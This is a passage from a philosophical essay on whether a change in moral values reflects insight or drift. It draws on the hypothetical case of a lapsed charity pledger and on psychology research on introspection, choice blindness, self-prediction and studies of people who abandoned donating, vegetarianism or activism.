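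Accidents can also put people where they can see something. A man campaigns for ramps in public buildings because his brother lost the use of his legs in an accident. Without the accident, he would probably never have thought about ramps. But pushing a wheelchair to a flight of steps showed him how a building can shut someone out, and he can show a city councillor the same steps. Ana's colleagues showed her nothing like this about strangers, and she would have little to point to if someone asked what she had seen. Motherhood is again in between. A mother could describe how completely a small child depends on her parents, but other people's children depend on theirs just as much.

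### The charge of judging by origins

A common objection to this view is that it confuses where a value came from with whether it is good. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. That origin doesn't count against the structure, because chemists could test it. Similarly, if a man takes up prison reform to impress his friends, the case for reforming prisons is as strong as it was before.

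Defenders can answer that people can't test values by experiment, and that when a person can't check a conclusion independently, how she reached it makes up more of the evidence. They are right, which is why debunking arguments matter more in ethics than in chemistry. But people can still examine an argument for partiality on its merits, however they came across it.

The more serious difficulty is that a good process can lead to a bad result. Someone may think carefully and without self-deception for a year and still go wrong because of a premise that everyone around her accepts. An examiner who looked only at the causes of her change would find nothing to criticize. So looking at the cause of a change can rule out insight but can't confirm it, unless "insight" just means having thought properly.

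A preference that starts for a bad reason can also gain good ones later. Suppose a man who can't afford a car starts cycling to work and soon declares, out of sour grapes, that driving is for lazy people. Ten years later he can afford a car, but he still cycles because he sleeps better and enjoys the canal in the morning. His preference began as an adaptation, but he now has good reasons for it, and it would be strange to tell him that he doesn't really prefer cycling.

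A person can have good reasons for a view without holding it because of them. Elster notes that a man who believes he is about to be promoted may have excellent evidence for it, even though he would have believed it anyway out of wishful thinking. The difference depends on what would happen if the reasons failed. If the canal path closed and the cyclist's knees began to hurt, would he buy a car, or would he find new reasons for cycling? Ana, too, may have drifted into partiality and only examined it at 36. If a strong objection would now make her reconsider, she has come to hold her view because of her reasons. If she would only look for a better argument for the same side, she still holds it out of habit, though she may be unable to tell, since people often misreport what moved them.

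## Whether a person can tell from the inside

Ana would have to know a good deal about herself to use the tests described so far. She would need to remember her old argument to check it for a missing step, identify what caused the change, and predict what she would endorse after long reflection. Psychologists have tested people on abilities like these, though usually with less important questions than how to live.

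### Giving reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off on the first things they see. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, many with a worried glance at the interviewer. A survey of 378 people about four different nightgowns also showed a position effect.

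Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people rarely observe what causes their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people name a cause that sounds plausible, and they are right if it happens to be the real one. This would explain why they also report influences that had no effect. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving, and students who hadn't read it expected that it would.

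The evidence closest to morality comes from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when more people are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and the participants kept denying it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may be reluctant to admit that something so trivial kept them from helping. If so, their answers are even less useful for finding out what influenced them.

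If Nisbett and Wilson are right, Ana will tend to say an essay on partiality changed her mind, whether or not it did, because an essay is a plausible reason to change one's mind. Nine years of lunches with well-paid colleagues are a much less obvious cause. Her old friend, who suspects it was the money, may only be using a different stock explanation.

These studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations because they expected people to be wrong in them, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. A person who says she chose the stockings for their knit may be right that the knit mattered more to her than the position. The results also show only that position affected choices on average, not which people it affected, so they don't show that any particular person gave a false reason.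 Nisbett and Wilson don't claim that people could never report such causes accurately, for instance with training or if interrupted at the right moment.

*A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed the psychologist White's data and found no evidence for his claim that people do better when they remember what happened while they were deciding.

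More recent work gives more support to introspection. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people made choices and then described how they thought they had made them. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices. Accuracy varied widely, but people were often highly accurate. They did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, and better than informed observers.

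The two sets of results are compatible. Someone choosing a flat may know that she cared more about the rent than about the walk to work, and still not know why she cares more about rent than she did five years ago. Likewise, we can probably trust Ana when she says that the mortgage now comes before malaria nets. But she needs to know how her priorities changed, and the studies that favour introspection did not cover that.

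### Remembering the old view

People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who had all been for it or all against it. A fourth student in each group was working for the experimenters and had come with good arguments for the opposite side.

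The discussion made the opponents of busing much less opposed and turned most of the supporters into opponents. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the experimenters would check their recall against those answers. Students in a control group remembered theirs very accurately. The students who had been in the discussions remembered having held something like their new opinions. On average, the original supporters recalled having opposed busing, and more strongly than the original opponents recalled opposing it. None of them said the discussion had changed their position, although many said it had made them more aware of the issues.

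The study covered one issue, and its subjects were teenagers who had just heard a well-prepared speaker their own age. Some of them may have been embarrassed to admit that they had been persuaded. But Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) found much the same with a different method. They asked students to write essays against their own views, which shifted the students' opinions. The students then reported that they had held their new opinions a week earlier.

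Psychologists have usually explained such shifts by discomfort. On this account, someone who freely chooses to write an essay she disagrees with feels the conflict and changes her belief to reduce it. Vaidis et al. (2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with almost 5,000 people. Writing the essay did change people's opinions, but it changed them no more when they had been free to refuse. If discomfort at their own choice were the cause, the change should have been larger. People do come to agree with what they do or say, but the usual explanation is now in some doubt, which is a reason to be more cautious about saying that Ana in arrears dropped her belief because it made her uncomfortable.

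If Ana's memory has changed along with her values, she may not see anything that needs explaining. She might say she always had doubts about the tenth. Taylor's transition arguments then become hard to use, because a person who has forgotten her old reasons will easily believe she never had good ones. Her old friend may know no better than Ana why she changed, but he heard what she said at 22, and if she wrote him a long letter about the sick child next door, he can show it to her.

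### Arguing for the other side

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was among the most cited on consciousness, but nobody was running a research programme that continued it. Members of the same group had begun to study what they call *choice blindness* by secretly switching the outcome of a person's choice and seeing whether she notices.

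Hall, Johansson and Strandberg applied the switch to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people walking through a park a clipboard with twelve statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements to the first page. When a participant turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered a new version in which two of the statements were reversed. The ratings did not change, so a person who had firmly opposed surveillance now appeared firmly in favour of it.

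The researchers asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually saying that they must have misread the question. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals. Three raters then judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. For 53 percent of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

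People noticed a reversal more often when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active people did better on issues from the news, so having acted on an opinion may help people keep track of it.

Hall's experiment does not show that these people had no moral values or that they lost them during it. Most of us trust a form we have just filled in ourselves. Most of us also see reasons both for protecting privacy and for catching terrorists, and the form may simply have prompted people to give one set of reasons rather than the other. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to like the switched option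 better, but the measurements they mention were taken within seconds of the choice, and nobody in Hall's experiment had to live by the answer for a week.

The experiment counts more heavily against the idea that if someone has good reasons ready for a view, those reasons led them to it. If people can produce coherent reasons for a position a few minutes after rejecting it, then Ana's ability to defend partiality is little evidence that the arguments for it persuaded her. She could probably defend the tenth quite well too, if someone handed her the pledge and asked her to explain it.

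### Expecting to stay the same

People's predictions about themselves matter to anyone who relies on what she would endorse in other conditions, and they bear on how final her present view feels. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten things were to them, including success, security and pleasure. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 22-year-olds expected to change by 32 with how much 32-year-olds remembered changing since 22.

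At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. Quoidbach and his colleagues concluded that we tend to think we have finally become who we will remain. If so, Ana's sense at 34 that she now knows what matters is weak evidence that she does, since she may well have felt the same at 22.

Jarrett's main complaint in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013) is that the researchers followed nobody over time. Perhaps people expect the right amount of change but remember more change than actually happened. Jarrett also points out that someone who expects to change may not know in which direction. A man who thinks he could become either more or less ambitious may do best to predict his current score.

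Quoidbach and his colleagues partly foresaw both objections. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change, over ten years. This question doesn't require anyone to name a direction, and the same gap appeared. For personality, they also compared their figures with those from a study that tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart. In that study, agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. This suggests the predictions were wrong and the memories about right, but the two studies used different questionnaires. Quoidbach and his colleagues had no such check for values.

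In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, asking about their values, among other things, at the start and at the end. The students were about 22 on average, Ana's age when she pledged. Their answers changed more than they had predicted at the start and more than they remembered at the end. So memory was also unreliable, but in the opposite direction from the one Jarrett suspected.

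They were especially bad at predicting decline, which for values meant caring less about something. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell over the year had predicted a gain of almost 4 points on a 100-point scale but lost about 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of almost 8 points and gained about 13. Errors about values followed the same pattern. A 22-year-old who pledges a tenth of her income may therefore find it easier to imagine becoming more generous than becoming less generous.

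Part of this gap may come from the measurements. People's answers vary a little from day to day even when nothing about them has changed. Two answers given a year apart each vary separately, while a prediction made in the same sitting as the first answer probably shares much of that answer's variation. Adding up the absolute differences then makes actual change look too large. Consistent with this, the only measure that did not show the general pattern was the longer personality questionnaire, which gave more stable results over two weeks than the short one. The finding that people neglect decline is harder to explain this way, since random variation should push scores up as often as down. It could still exaggerate the difference between the two groups, because a student who happened to answer high on the first day would tend to appear among those who declined.

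Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed three waves of an American survey and found that people had underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that only 36 percent of people in the same survey had expected too little change, while 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had expected too much. Both findings can be right, because large errors by a minority can move an average. The illusion, if it is one, is therefore only a tendency, and Ana cannot assume that she has it.

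### The true self

People who have changed often say that they have become who they really were all along. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied when others would agree by asking participants to read about people who had changed, for better or worse, and judge whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Participants were more likely to say it did when the change was morally good. In a second study, liberals and conservatives each saw the true self more often in changes that fitted their own political values.

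This has held up better than many findings in social psychology. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans, using plans they had registered in advance, and found support for both results. The effect in the first study was smaller than in the original. On one measure, the kind of change accounted for about 20 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained, down from 39 percent. The political effect was much larger, at 35 percent compared with 4 percent, but Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and let people describe themselves as independents.

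The same tendency affects whether people see a lapse. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments indicating that people believe everyone has a true self that calls them to be good, and that this belief influences what they think a person values and whether they think that person has shown weakness of will. Suppose a man who was raised to disapprove of gambling places a bet, while part of him thinks it is harmless fun. An observer who disapproves of gambling may think he has given in to temptation, while one who thinks his upbringing was absurdly strict may think he is finally doing what he really wants.

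The participants judged other people, so the studies don't directly show how people judge themselves. But if approving of a change makes it look like the true self emerging, people should easily feel this about changes in their own values, because nearly everyone approves of the values they now hold. If Ana's colleague says that she has grown into herself since becoming a mother, and her old friend says that she isn't herself any more, they might both be reporting what they think of the tenth.

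### Conclusions that pay

The errors described so far can happen without a motive. Others seem to happen because the person would lose something by getting the answer right. Judgement shift is one example, if Holton is right, and experiments on meat and money provide more examples.

Most people who eat meat don't want to harm animals that have minds. Bastian and colleagues (2012) proposed that meat-eaters deal with this conflict partly by believing the animals have less mental capacity. In one of their studies, people rated the mental capacities of cows or sheep. Those who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards gave lower ratings than those who expected to eat fruit. Seeing the animals as having less of a mind also seemed to make people feel better.

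People in that study could keep the principle that it is wrong to hurt creatures with minds. Their interest in eating meat changed their factual belief about the animal's mind, so the principle restricted them less. In this way, a person can stop living by a value while still sincerely affirming it, as Ana might if she found it ever easier to believe that no charity does any good. But a rating that drops just before a meal may rise again afterwards, and the study does not show that eating beef permanently lowers people's view of cows.

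People can also protect their interests by not finding out how their choices affect others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) offered people either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, people could see their own payoffs but not the stranger's. The $6 option was as likely to be good for the stranger as bad, and they could find out which for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click. When the hidden amounts were the same as in the first version, well under half of all participants chose the equal split.

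The groups were small, with a few dozen people making the choices, but the result is hard to explain by a settled preference for either money or fairness. Anyone who cared only about the money would have taken it openly in the first version. Ana could do something similar by leaving the charity's newsletters unopened. She would not be telling herself anything false, and she might go several years without feeling that she had made a decision.

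### From minutes to years

In nearly all these experiments, the change took minutes and the experimenters caused it. A change of values over twelve years may be easier to recognise in some ways. The person has had time to think about it, friends have watched it happen, and she can test some of its possible causes by getting away from them for a while. People also care more about their religion or how they raise their children than about which stockings they pick or how they fill in a survey on a clipboard, so they may be more careful about them.

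In other ways a slow change is harder to see. No single lunch changed Ana's mind, so she has no event to remember. Students can lose track of an opinion within a week or two, and Ana has had much longer to lose track of hers. She also has no control group. Experimenters know that position influenced the choice of stockings because they can compare many people's choices, but neither Ana nor her friend can find out what she would think if she had taken a different job.

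The experiments show that a person can give a sincere and fluent but false account of how she changed without noticing anything wrong, though they do not show that such accounts are usually false. So when someone tells us that an argument changed her mind, her report is evidence, but weaker evidence than she thinks, and we need to look at what else we know about her.

### The convenience test

We often know whether a change in values is convenient for the person. Suppose someone's new values save her money or trouble, and she is sincerely convinced of them. We can ask how likely each of these facts would be if she had gained insight, and how likely if she had drifted. We can then combine the answers using Bayes' theorem. The numbers here are invented, and for simplicity they cover only insight and drift, leaving out other possibilities such as honest mistakes.

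Imagine 2,000 people who have changed their values, half by insight and half by drift. Insight sometimes favours a person's interests and sometimes goes against them, so suppose that half of the people with insight end up with self-serving values. Drift usually leads towards comfort, so suppose that 90 percent of the drifters do. That makes 1,400 people whose new values are self-serving, 500 by insight and 900 by drift. Before we ask any of them how sure they are, the chance that one of them has gained insight is about 36 percent.

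Now suppose that 95 percent of people with insight are sincerely convinced, and 80 percent of drifters are too. (This assumes that convenience makes no difference to how convinced people are within either group.) Of the people whose change was convenient, 475 are convinced and have gained insight, and 720 are convinced and have drifted. The same result in symbols is:

P(insight | convenient and convinced) = (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.40

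Conviction has raised the chance of insight only from 36 to 40 percent, because people who have drifted are nearly as likely to feel it as people who have gained insight. Feeling sure is evidence of insight only to the extent that people would feel sure less often if they had drifted, though they naturally give the feeling great weight.

The test favors insight, however, when a change goes against a person's interests. On the same numbers, this is true of half of the insights and only a tenth of the drifts, so a person who makes such a change and is convinced by it has an 86 percent chance of having gained insight. The test would favor insight in the case of William Henry Brisbane, who bought back slaves in order to free them. The result also depends on how common we assume drift and insight are. Someone who thinks drift is four times as common as insight would put the chance of insight at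 about 14 percent for a convinced person whose change was convenient.

One reason to be careful with the test is that some true conclusions are convenient. A nurse who has believed for years that she may never refuse an extra shift may come to see that she can sometimes say no, and a woman whose church taught her to stay with a violent husband may conclude that she has no duty to stay. Both gain a great deal from the change. If we held that against them, we would be asking for the most proof from the people with the heaviest burdens. The test partly allows for this by assuming that half of all insights are convenient. The other reason is that the test can't show whether a particular conclusion is true.

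The other reason is that people can be biased towards self-denial. Some feel guilty about any pleasure, and some enjoy being the person who gives up the most. Their drift may be towards harder and harder demands. If only 30 percent of such a person's drifts would be self-serving, and the other numbers stay the same, a convenient change that convinces her has a 66 percent chance of being insight. Convenience would then be evidence of insight. The 90 percent figure was a guess about people in general, so a person who uses the test on herself has to ask which way she usually leans. Because she may be wrong about that too, it would be sensible to ask someone who has lived with her.

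Partiality saves Ana up to 5,400 a year, so on the first set of numbers she should think it somewhat more likely that she drifted than that she learned something, however certain she feels. The order of events is better evidence than her certainty. If reading persuaded her of partiality, she may have notes in the margin of a book, or a long e-mail to a friend, from before her giving fell. Suppose that 60 percent of people with insight would have such a record, but only 10 percent of drifters. Finding one would raise the chance that she learned something from 40 to about 80 percent. Someone who had already stopped giving and wanted an excuse might also have written such notes, so she should check their dates against her bank statements.

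## What happens when people stop living by a value

The convenience test was based on the assumption that drift and insight are equally common, for lack of real figures. Studies of people who gave up a commitment might provide better numbers. Researchers have tracked donors, vegetarians, medical students and civil-rights volunteers, in one case for twenty years. But few of these studies recorded both what people did and what those same people said they valued.

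### Donors who drop out

In 2018 Joey Savoie, an effective altruist for about five years, looked at what had become of 38 people he met in his first year. All had identified with the movement for at least six months and had done something for it, such as taking a pledge or running a local group. Because some gave mainly time, he grouped them by how large a part the movement played in their lives, calling 16 of them "50 percent donors" and 22 "10 percent donors". Five years on, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at roughly their old level, and nobody had moved up from the lower group. Most of the people he talked to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. He found no single reason why people became less involved, though a first job, a move, a marriage or a child often played a part.

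Savoie judged drift by conduct, so a donor who switched charities had not drifted, but one who cut her giving to pay a child's medical bills had. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, also shows that the losses among the larger donors were less drastic than they seem. Savoie estimated that about three quarters of those who left the 50 percent group had moved to the 10 percent level, which would mean that about 5 of the 16 gave less and only 2 gave up entirely.

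Todd collected several other estimates, including one for the 69 people on the guest list of a 2014 retreat. Six years later, he and his colleagues judged that about ten of them had dropped out. Only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd deliberately doesn't assess whether people left for good or bad reasons. It is also unclear why the speakers stayed, since 20 of the 24 were working at effective altruist organisations, which paid their salaries and probably supplied many of their friends. A count of people who leave would miss anyone who goes on doing the work after losing the value. One effective altruist told an interviewer that their reasons for working on behalf of animals sometimes seemed to be less about animals than about showing somebody something.

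Marisa Jurczyk interviewed eighteen effective altruists for her undergraduate thesis. Three said they had moved away from the movement's values, though none had left the movement. One blamed conflicts with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and moving away from a city with an active group. When Jurczyk asked participants more generally why they or others might leave, fifteen mentioned losing their connection to the community, and twelve mentioned competing values, such as family, comfort or another cause.

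Burnout sounds like fading motivation, and losing touch with like-minded friends sounds like the start of drift. A growing family could change someone's circumstances or the order of her values. One interviewee described their own case as a change in the order of their values, saying they had not come to value effective altruism less so much as to value their health and sanity a lot more. Another, who had given a tenth for ten years, thought that serious drift happens when people exhaust themselves trying to live up to a value and then reject it to stop feeling like failures. Ana did much the same when she was in arrears, but the interviewee's explanation was one person's theory about other people.

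Jurczyk had great difficulty reaching people who had left the movement. She asked her participants to refer some, but only two agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved. So we learn from her interviews mainly why committed people think others leave, and people's reports of such reasons are unreliable even when they are explaining their own behavior.

### What silence means

The larger counts rely on records. Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* used the movement's own surveys to estimate in two ways how many people stay. Of those who gave an e-mail address in 2015, 15 percent took the survey with the same address three years later. This figure is too low, because people change their addresses. Wildeford also compared the number of people who took an early survey with the number who said in 2018 that they had joined by then, which suggested that around 60 percent stay for four or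 five years. This figure may be too high, because people who joined early but skipped the first survey offset those who left. Both methods measure whether people fill in a questionnaire, and someone might stop doing that but still give as much as before.

Giving What We Can has records of actual donations. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, examined how many people who had taken the 10 percent pledge between 2013 and 2023 recorded any gift in each later year. He fitted a curve to the results:

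P(t) = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

Here P is the percentage of pledgers who record a gift, and t is the number of years since they pledged. The curve starts at 59 percent, falls to 44 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 29 percent after five, and then barely changes. Even this level may be too high, because some pledgers had set up recurring entries, which stayed in the records until somebody cancelled them.

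Pledgers don't have to record their donations, so Whitfield tried to find out whether those who recorded nothing had given. About 65 percent of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded nothing that year. Only about a tenth of the non-recorders in his sample answered a first survey, and 28 of those 48 said they had given. He suspected that people who had given were more likely to reply, so he followed up with 50 who hadn't answered. Six reported an amount, which was zero in each case, and two others said they had donated but gave no amount. If everyone who ignored the first survey was like those six, only about 5 percent of the non-recorders gave to highly effective charities in 2023, and only about 40 percent of all pledgers did.

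Most of the people who answered the follow-up said they meant to give in future or had no income. If they were typical, most of the missing gifts would be due to lapses or changed circumstances, and few to changed values. But Whitfield points out that people who still intend to keep the pledge were probably more likely to reply. People who have decided the pledge was a mistake, or have stopped thinking about it, have little reason to answer an e-mail about it, and we would need their histories to compare insight with drift.

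Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had estimated, although those who stay give more over time. People who started with a temporary Trial Pledge and then took the 10 percent pledge were much more likely to continue than the average pledger. The trial may have helped them form a habit, or those who would have dropped out may have done so during the trial, before taking the full pledge.

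Most of the losses come within two years of the pledge, too soon to be the result of a decade among well-paid colleagues. When someone stops within months, the resolution probably never became a habit, though a quick change of mind is also possible. The Ana who first missed a year at 29 had already given for seven years, so she belongs to the minority who got past the early losses, and we can learn little from these figures about what happened to her afterwards.

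### Going back to meat

Far more people have abandoned vegetarianism than have abandoned a giving pledge. In 2014 Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, published a survey of more than 11,000 American adults. About 2 percent were vegetarian or vegan, and another 10 percent used to be. From this Faunalytics calculated that 84 percent of people who adopt such a diet abandon it. Around a third of the former vegetarians and vegans had quit within three months, and just over half in less than a year.

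The 84 percent figure is easy to misread because Faunalytics compared everyone who had ever given up the diet with everyone who was keeping to it at the time, rather than following people over time. A woman who tried vegetarianism for six weeks in 1985 counts as much as one who has kept to it since then. The figure also doesn't show how many current vegetarians will give up later.

Many of those who went back to meat may never have had the value that an animal advocate would say they lost. Health was the only motive that a majority of the former vegetarians and vegans mentioned, while majorities of the current ones mentioned several, including protecting animals. A man who stops eating meat to lower his cholesterol, then starts again when his doctor prescribes a pill, still has the same goal. But people may remember their old motives as more like their present ones than they were, as students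 did with their opinions on busing. Someone who gave up meat to protect animals and no longer cares about them could sincerely recall having done it only for health.

Faunalytics also found that 37 percent of former vegetarians and vegans were interested in resuming the diet. Those people look more like the procrastinating Ana than like someone who has changed her mind, at least if they are interested for their original reasons. It is harder to tell whether the other 63 percent learned something, drifted, or never cared much. Among all the former vegetarians and vegans, 63 percent said they had disliked sticking out because of their diet. That is a good reason to find a diet hard, but it doesn't suggest that animals matter less.

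Hodson and Earle (2018), in *Conservatism predicts lapses from vegetarian/vegan diets to meat consumption*, compared 1,313 people who had either kept to a meatless diet or given it up. The more conservative people were more likely to have gone back to meat. Their analysis suggested that this was partly because they had been less concerned with animal rights and other questions of justice, and had felt less supported. This fits the idea that a diet lasts longer when people follow it because of a moral value. But Hodson and Earle measured politics and diet at the same time, so some people may have become more conservative after they started eating meat again.

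Surveying the same people over time avoids some of these problems. In *To meat or not to meat*, Milfont and colleagues (2021) used yearly surveys of more than 12,000 adults in New Zealand and found that people were more likely to switch from a meatless diet to eating meat than the other way round. Because the surveys were yearly, this result doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what they used to eat. But it doesn't show whether those who switched thought they had been wrong about animals.

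### The fate of idealism

Teachers at American medical schools in the 1950s often complained that students arrived wanting to help people and left as cynics. For *The Fate of Idealism in Medical School* (1958), Howard Becker and Blanche Geer spent long periods with students at a state medical school, joining them in classes and on ward rounds and listening to how they talked. They observed students at different stages of the course rather than following one class from beginning to end.

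The new students expected to learn everything a doctor might need to know. Within months they realised that nobody could, and began to study whatever they thought the faculty would ask about. Later, on the wards, they came to see patients partly as chances to learn, and were sometimes impatient with those whose illnesses had little to teach them. An outsider would have concluded that they had stopped caring. But as graduation approached, they began to talk again about how to practise good medicine, and now they discussed specific problems, such as what kind of practice would let them do it.

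Becker and Geer conclude that the cynicism was a response to the students' situation. The students had set their idealism aside because they could do little to act on it while they had examinations to pass. From outside, this looks like drift, but their circumstances had changed, and their values came back when the circumstances changed again. The change might also include some insight, since the students knew more at the end about what helping patients involves. However, students about to graduate have good reason to start sounding like doctors, and the evidence is what they said and did in front of two sociologists.

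Later researchers who used questionnaires did not always find a recovery. Hojat and colleagues (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Third Year*, measured empathy among 456 students at one medical school. Scores held steady for two years. They fell in the third, when students begin to spend their days with patients, and had not recovered by graduation. Colliver and colleagues (2010) reviewed several such studies and argued that the reported declines were very small and that many students had not answered. Empathy also differs somewhat from what Becker and Geer were describing. A tired student may feel less for her patients and still be as determined as ever to become a good doctor, which would be fading motivation at most.

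### After Freedom Summer

In 1964 civil-rights groups recruited students, most of them white and from the north, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering black voters and teaching in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and three civil-rights workers were murdered as the summer began. The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms, which showed that 720 applicants had gone and 239 had withdrawn after the organisers accepted them. He could therefore compare the volunteers with people who had wanted to do the same thing at the same time. About twenty years after that summer he surveyed 212 of the volunteers and 118 of those who had withdrawn, and published the results in *Freedom Summer* (1988).

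*Retention in EA* reports that 48 percent of the volunteers were active in some social movement twenty years later, compared with 33 percent of the no-shows. Few people in either group were very involved in the movement against nuclear weapons and power, but the share was higher among the volunteers (11 percent) than the no-shows (6 percent). McAdam also found that the volunteers held more left-wing views than the no-shows and earned less. Most of the volunteers did not fit the popular image of the comfortable ex-radical.

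Going to Mississippi may have made the difference. The volunteers lived for weeks with families who risked their homes by taking them in, and many came back with a much lower opinion of the federal government. But they also differed from the no-shows before they went. McAdam's earlier paper, *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), reports that the two groups seemed equally committed to the cause when they applied, but the volunteers belonged to more political organisations, had already been more active, and were more likely to have close friends who were also going. Those friends and organisations could have kept them active for twenty years even if the summer had not changed them.

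McAdam's research comes closer than most to separating values from conduct, because he had a record of what people believed in 1964 and later asked about both their politics and their activities. A volunteer who still held the old views in 1984 but belonged to no movement had probably lapsed, grown tired or taken on other duties. But the two measurements were twenty years apart, so it is hard to tell what happened in between. A volunteer who left politics in 1972 because she had lost faith in it, and returned in 1982 because her neighbours were organising, would appear never to have changed.

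The two groups were equally committed in 1964, and his results suggest that how strongly people believed in the cause did not decide who went. If so, asking Ana at 22 how strongly she believed in giving might not have told us much about whether she would still be giving at 34, and it might have been better to ask who her friends were.

### Choosing a life that fits

People who enter a new way of life often have different values from those who don't. The new life may have changed them, as the story about Ana's colleagues suggests, or they may have chosen it because their values already suited it. Psychologists call the first process *socialisation* and the second *selection*. They can tell the two apart only by measuring people's values near the start of the new life and again later.

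In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Anat Bardi and colleagues studied new police recruits, students of psychology and of business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation early on. The recruits, for example, did not need to learn police officers' values from the police. The evidence of socialisation was clearer among the migrants, whose lives had changed in more ways at once.

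If that pattern is general, the firm may not fully explain the change in Ana's values. She joined it at 25, and perhaps she was willing to work there because her concern for strangers had already begun to weaken. Having those colleagues would then have been as much a result of the change as a cause. By the same reasoning, becoming a parent, moving to a new suburb and making new friends would together be more likely to change her values than a new office alone.

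Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed the values of people of Finnish descent who were planning to leave Russia for Finland, and surveyed them again after they arrived. The migrants came to care more about security and everyone's welfare, and less about power and achievement. *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013) reports that these changes had partly reversed by a later survey. This resembles Elster's imagined case of sending the labourer back to the farm, except that the migrants stayed in Finland. Values that shift during an upheaval and shift back once life settles look more like a reaction to the upheaval than something learned, although people can also learn that their first impressions of a country were wrong.

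*Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo, 2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards security, tradition and conformity, which psychologists call conservation values. This is one of the closest results to Ana's case, but it is not quite the change she describes. In the scheme these psychologists use, caring about security competes mainly with wanting novelty and independence, while concern for all people competes mainly with wanting power and success. A mother could therefore become much more cautious and still think that strangers count for as much as before.

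Unlike the counts of donors and vegetarians, these studies measure values directly. But they rely on questionnaires and rarely check whether people's behavior changed too. "Equality" or "helping others" may also mean something different to a person at 34 than at 22, so comparing their scores can hide a change in their values or exaggerate it.

### When arguments change what people eat

Some earlier evidence suggested that arguments hardly affect how people live. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), 60 percent of ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

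Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer then ran an experiment, published as *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the control group.

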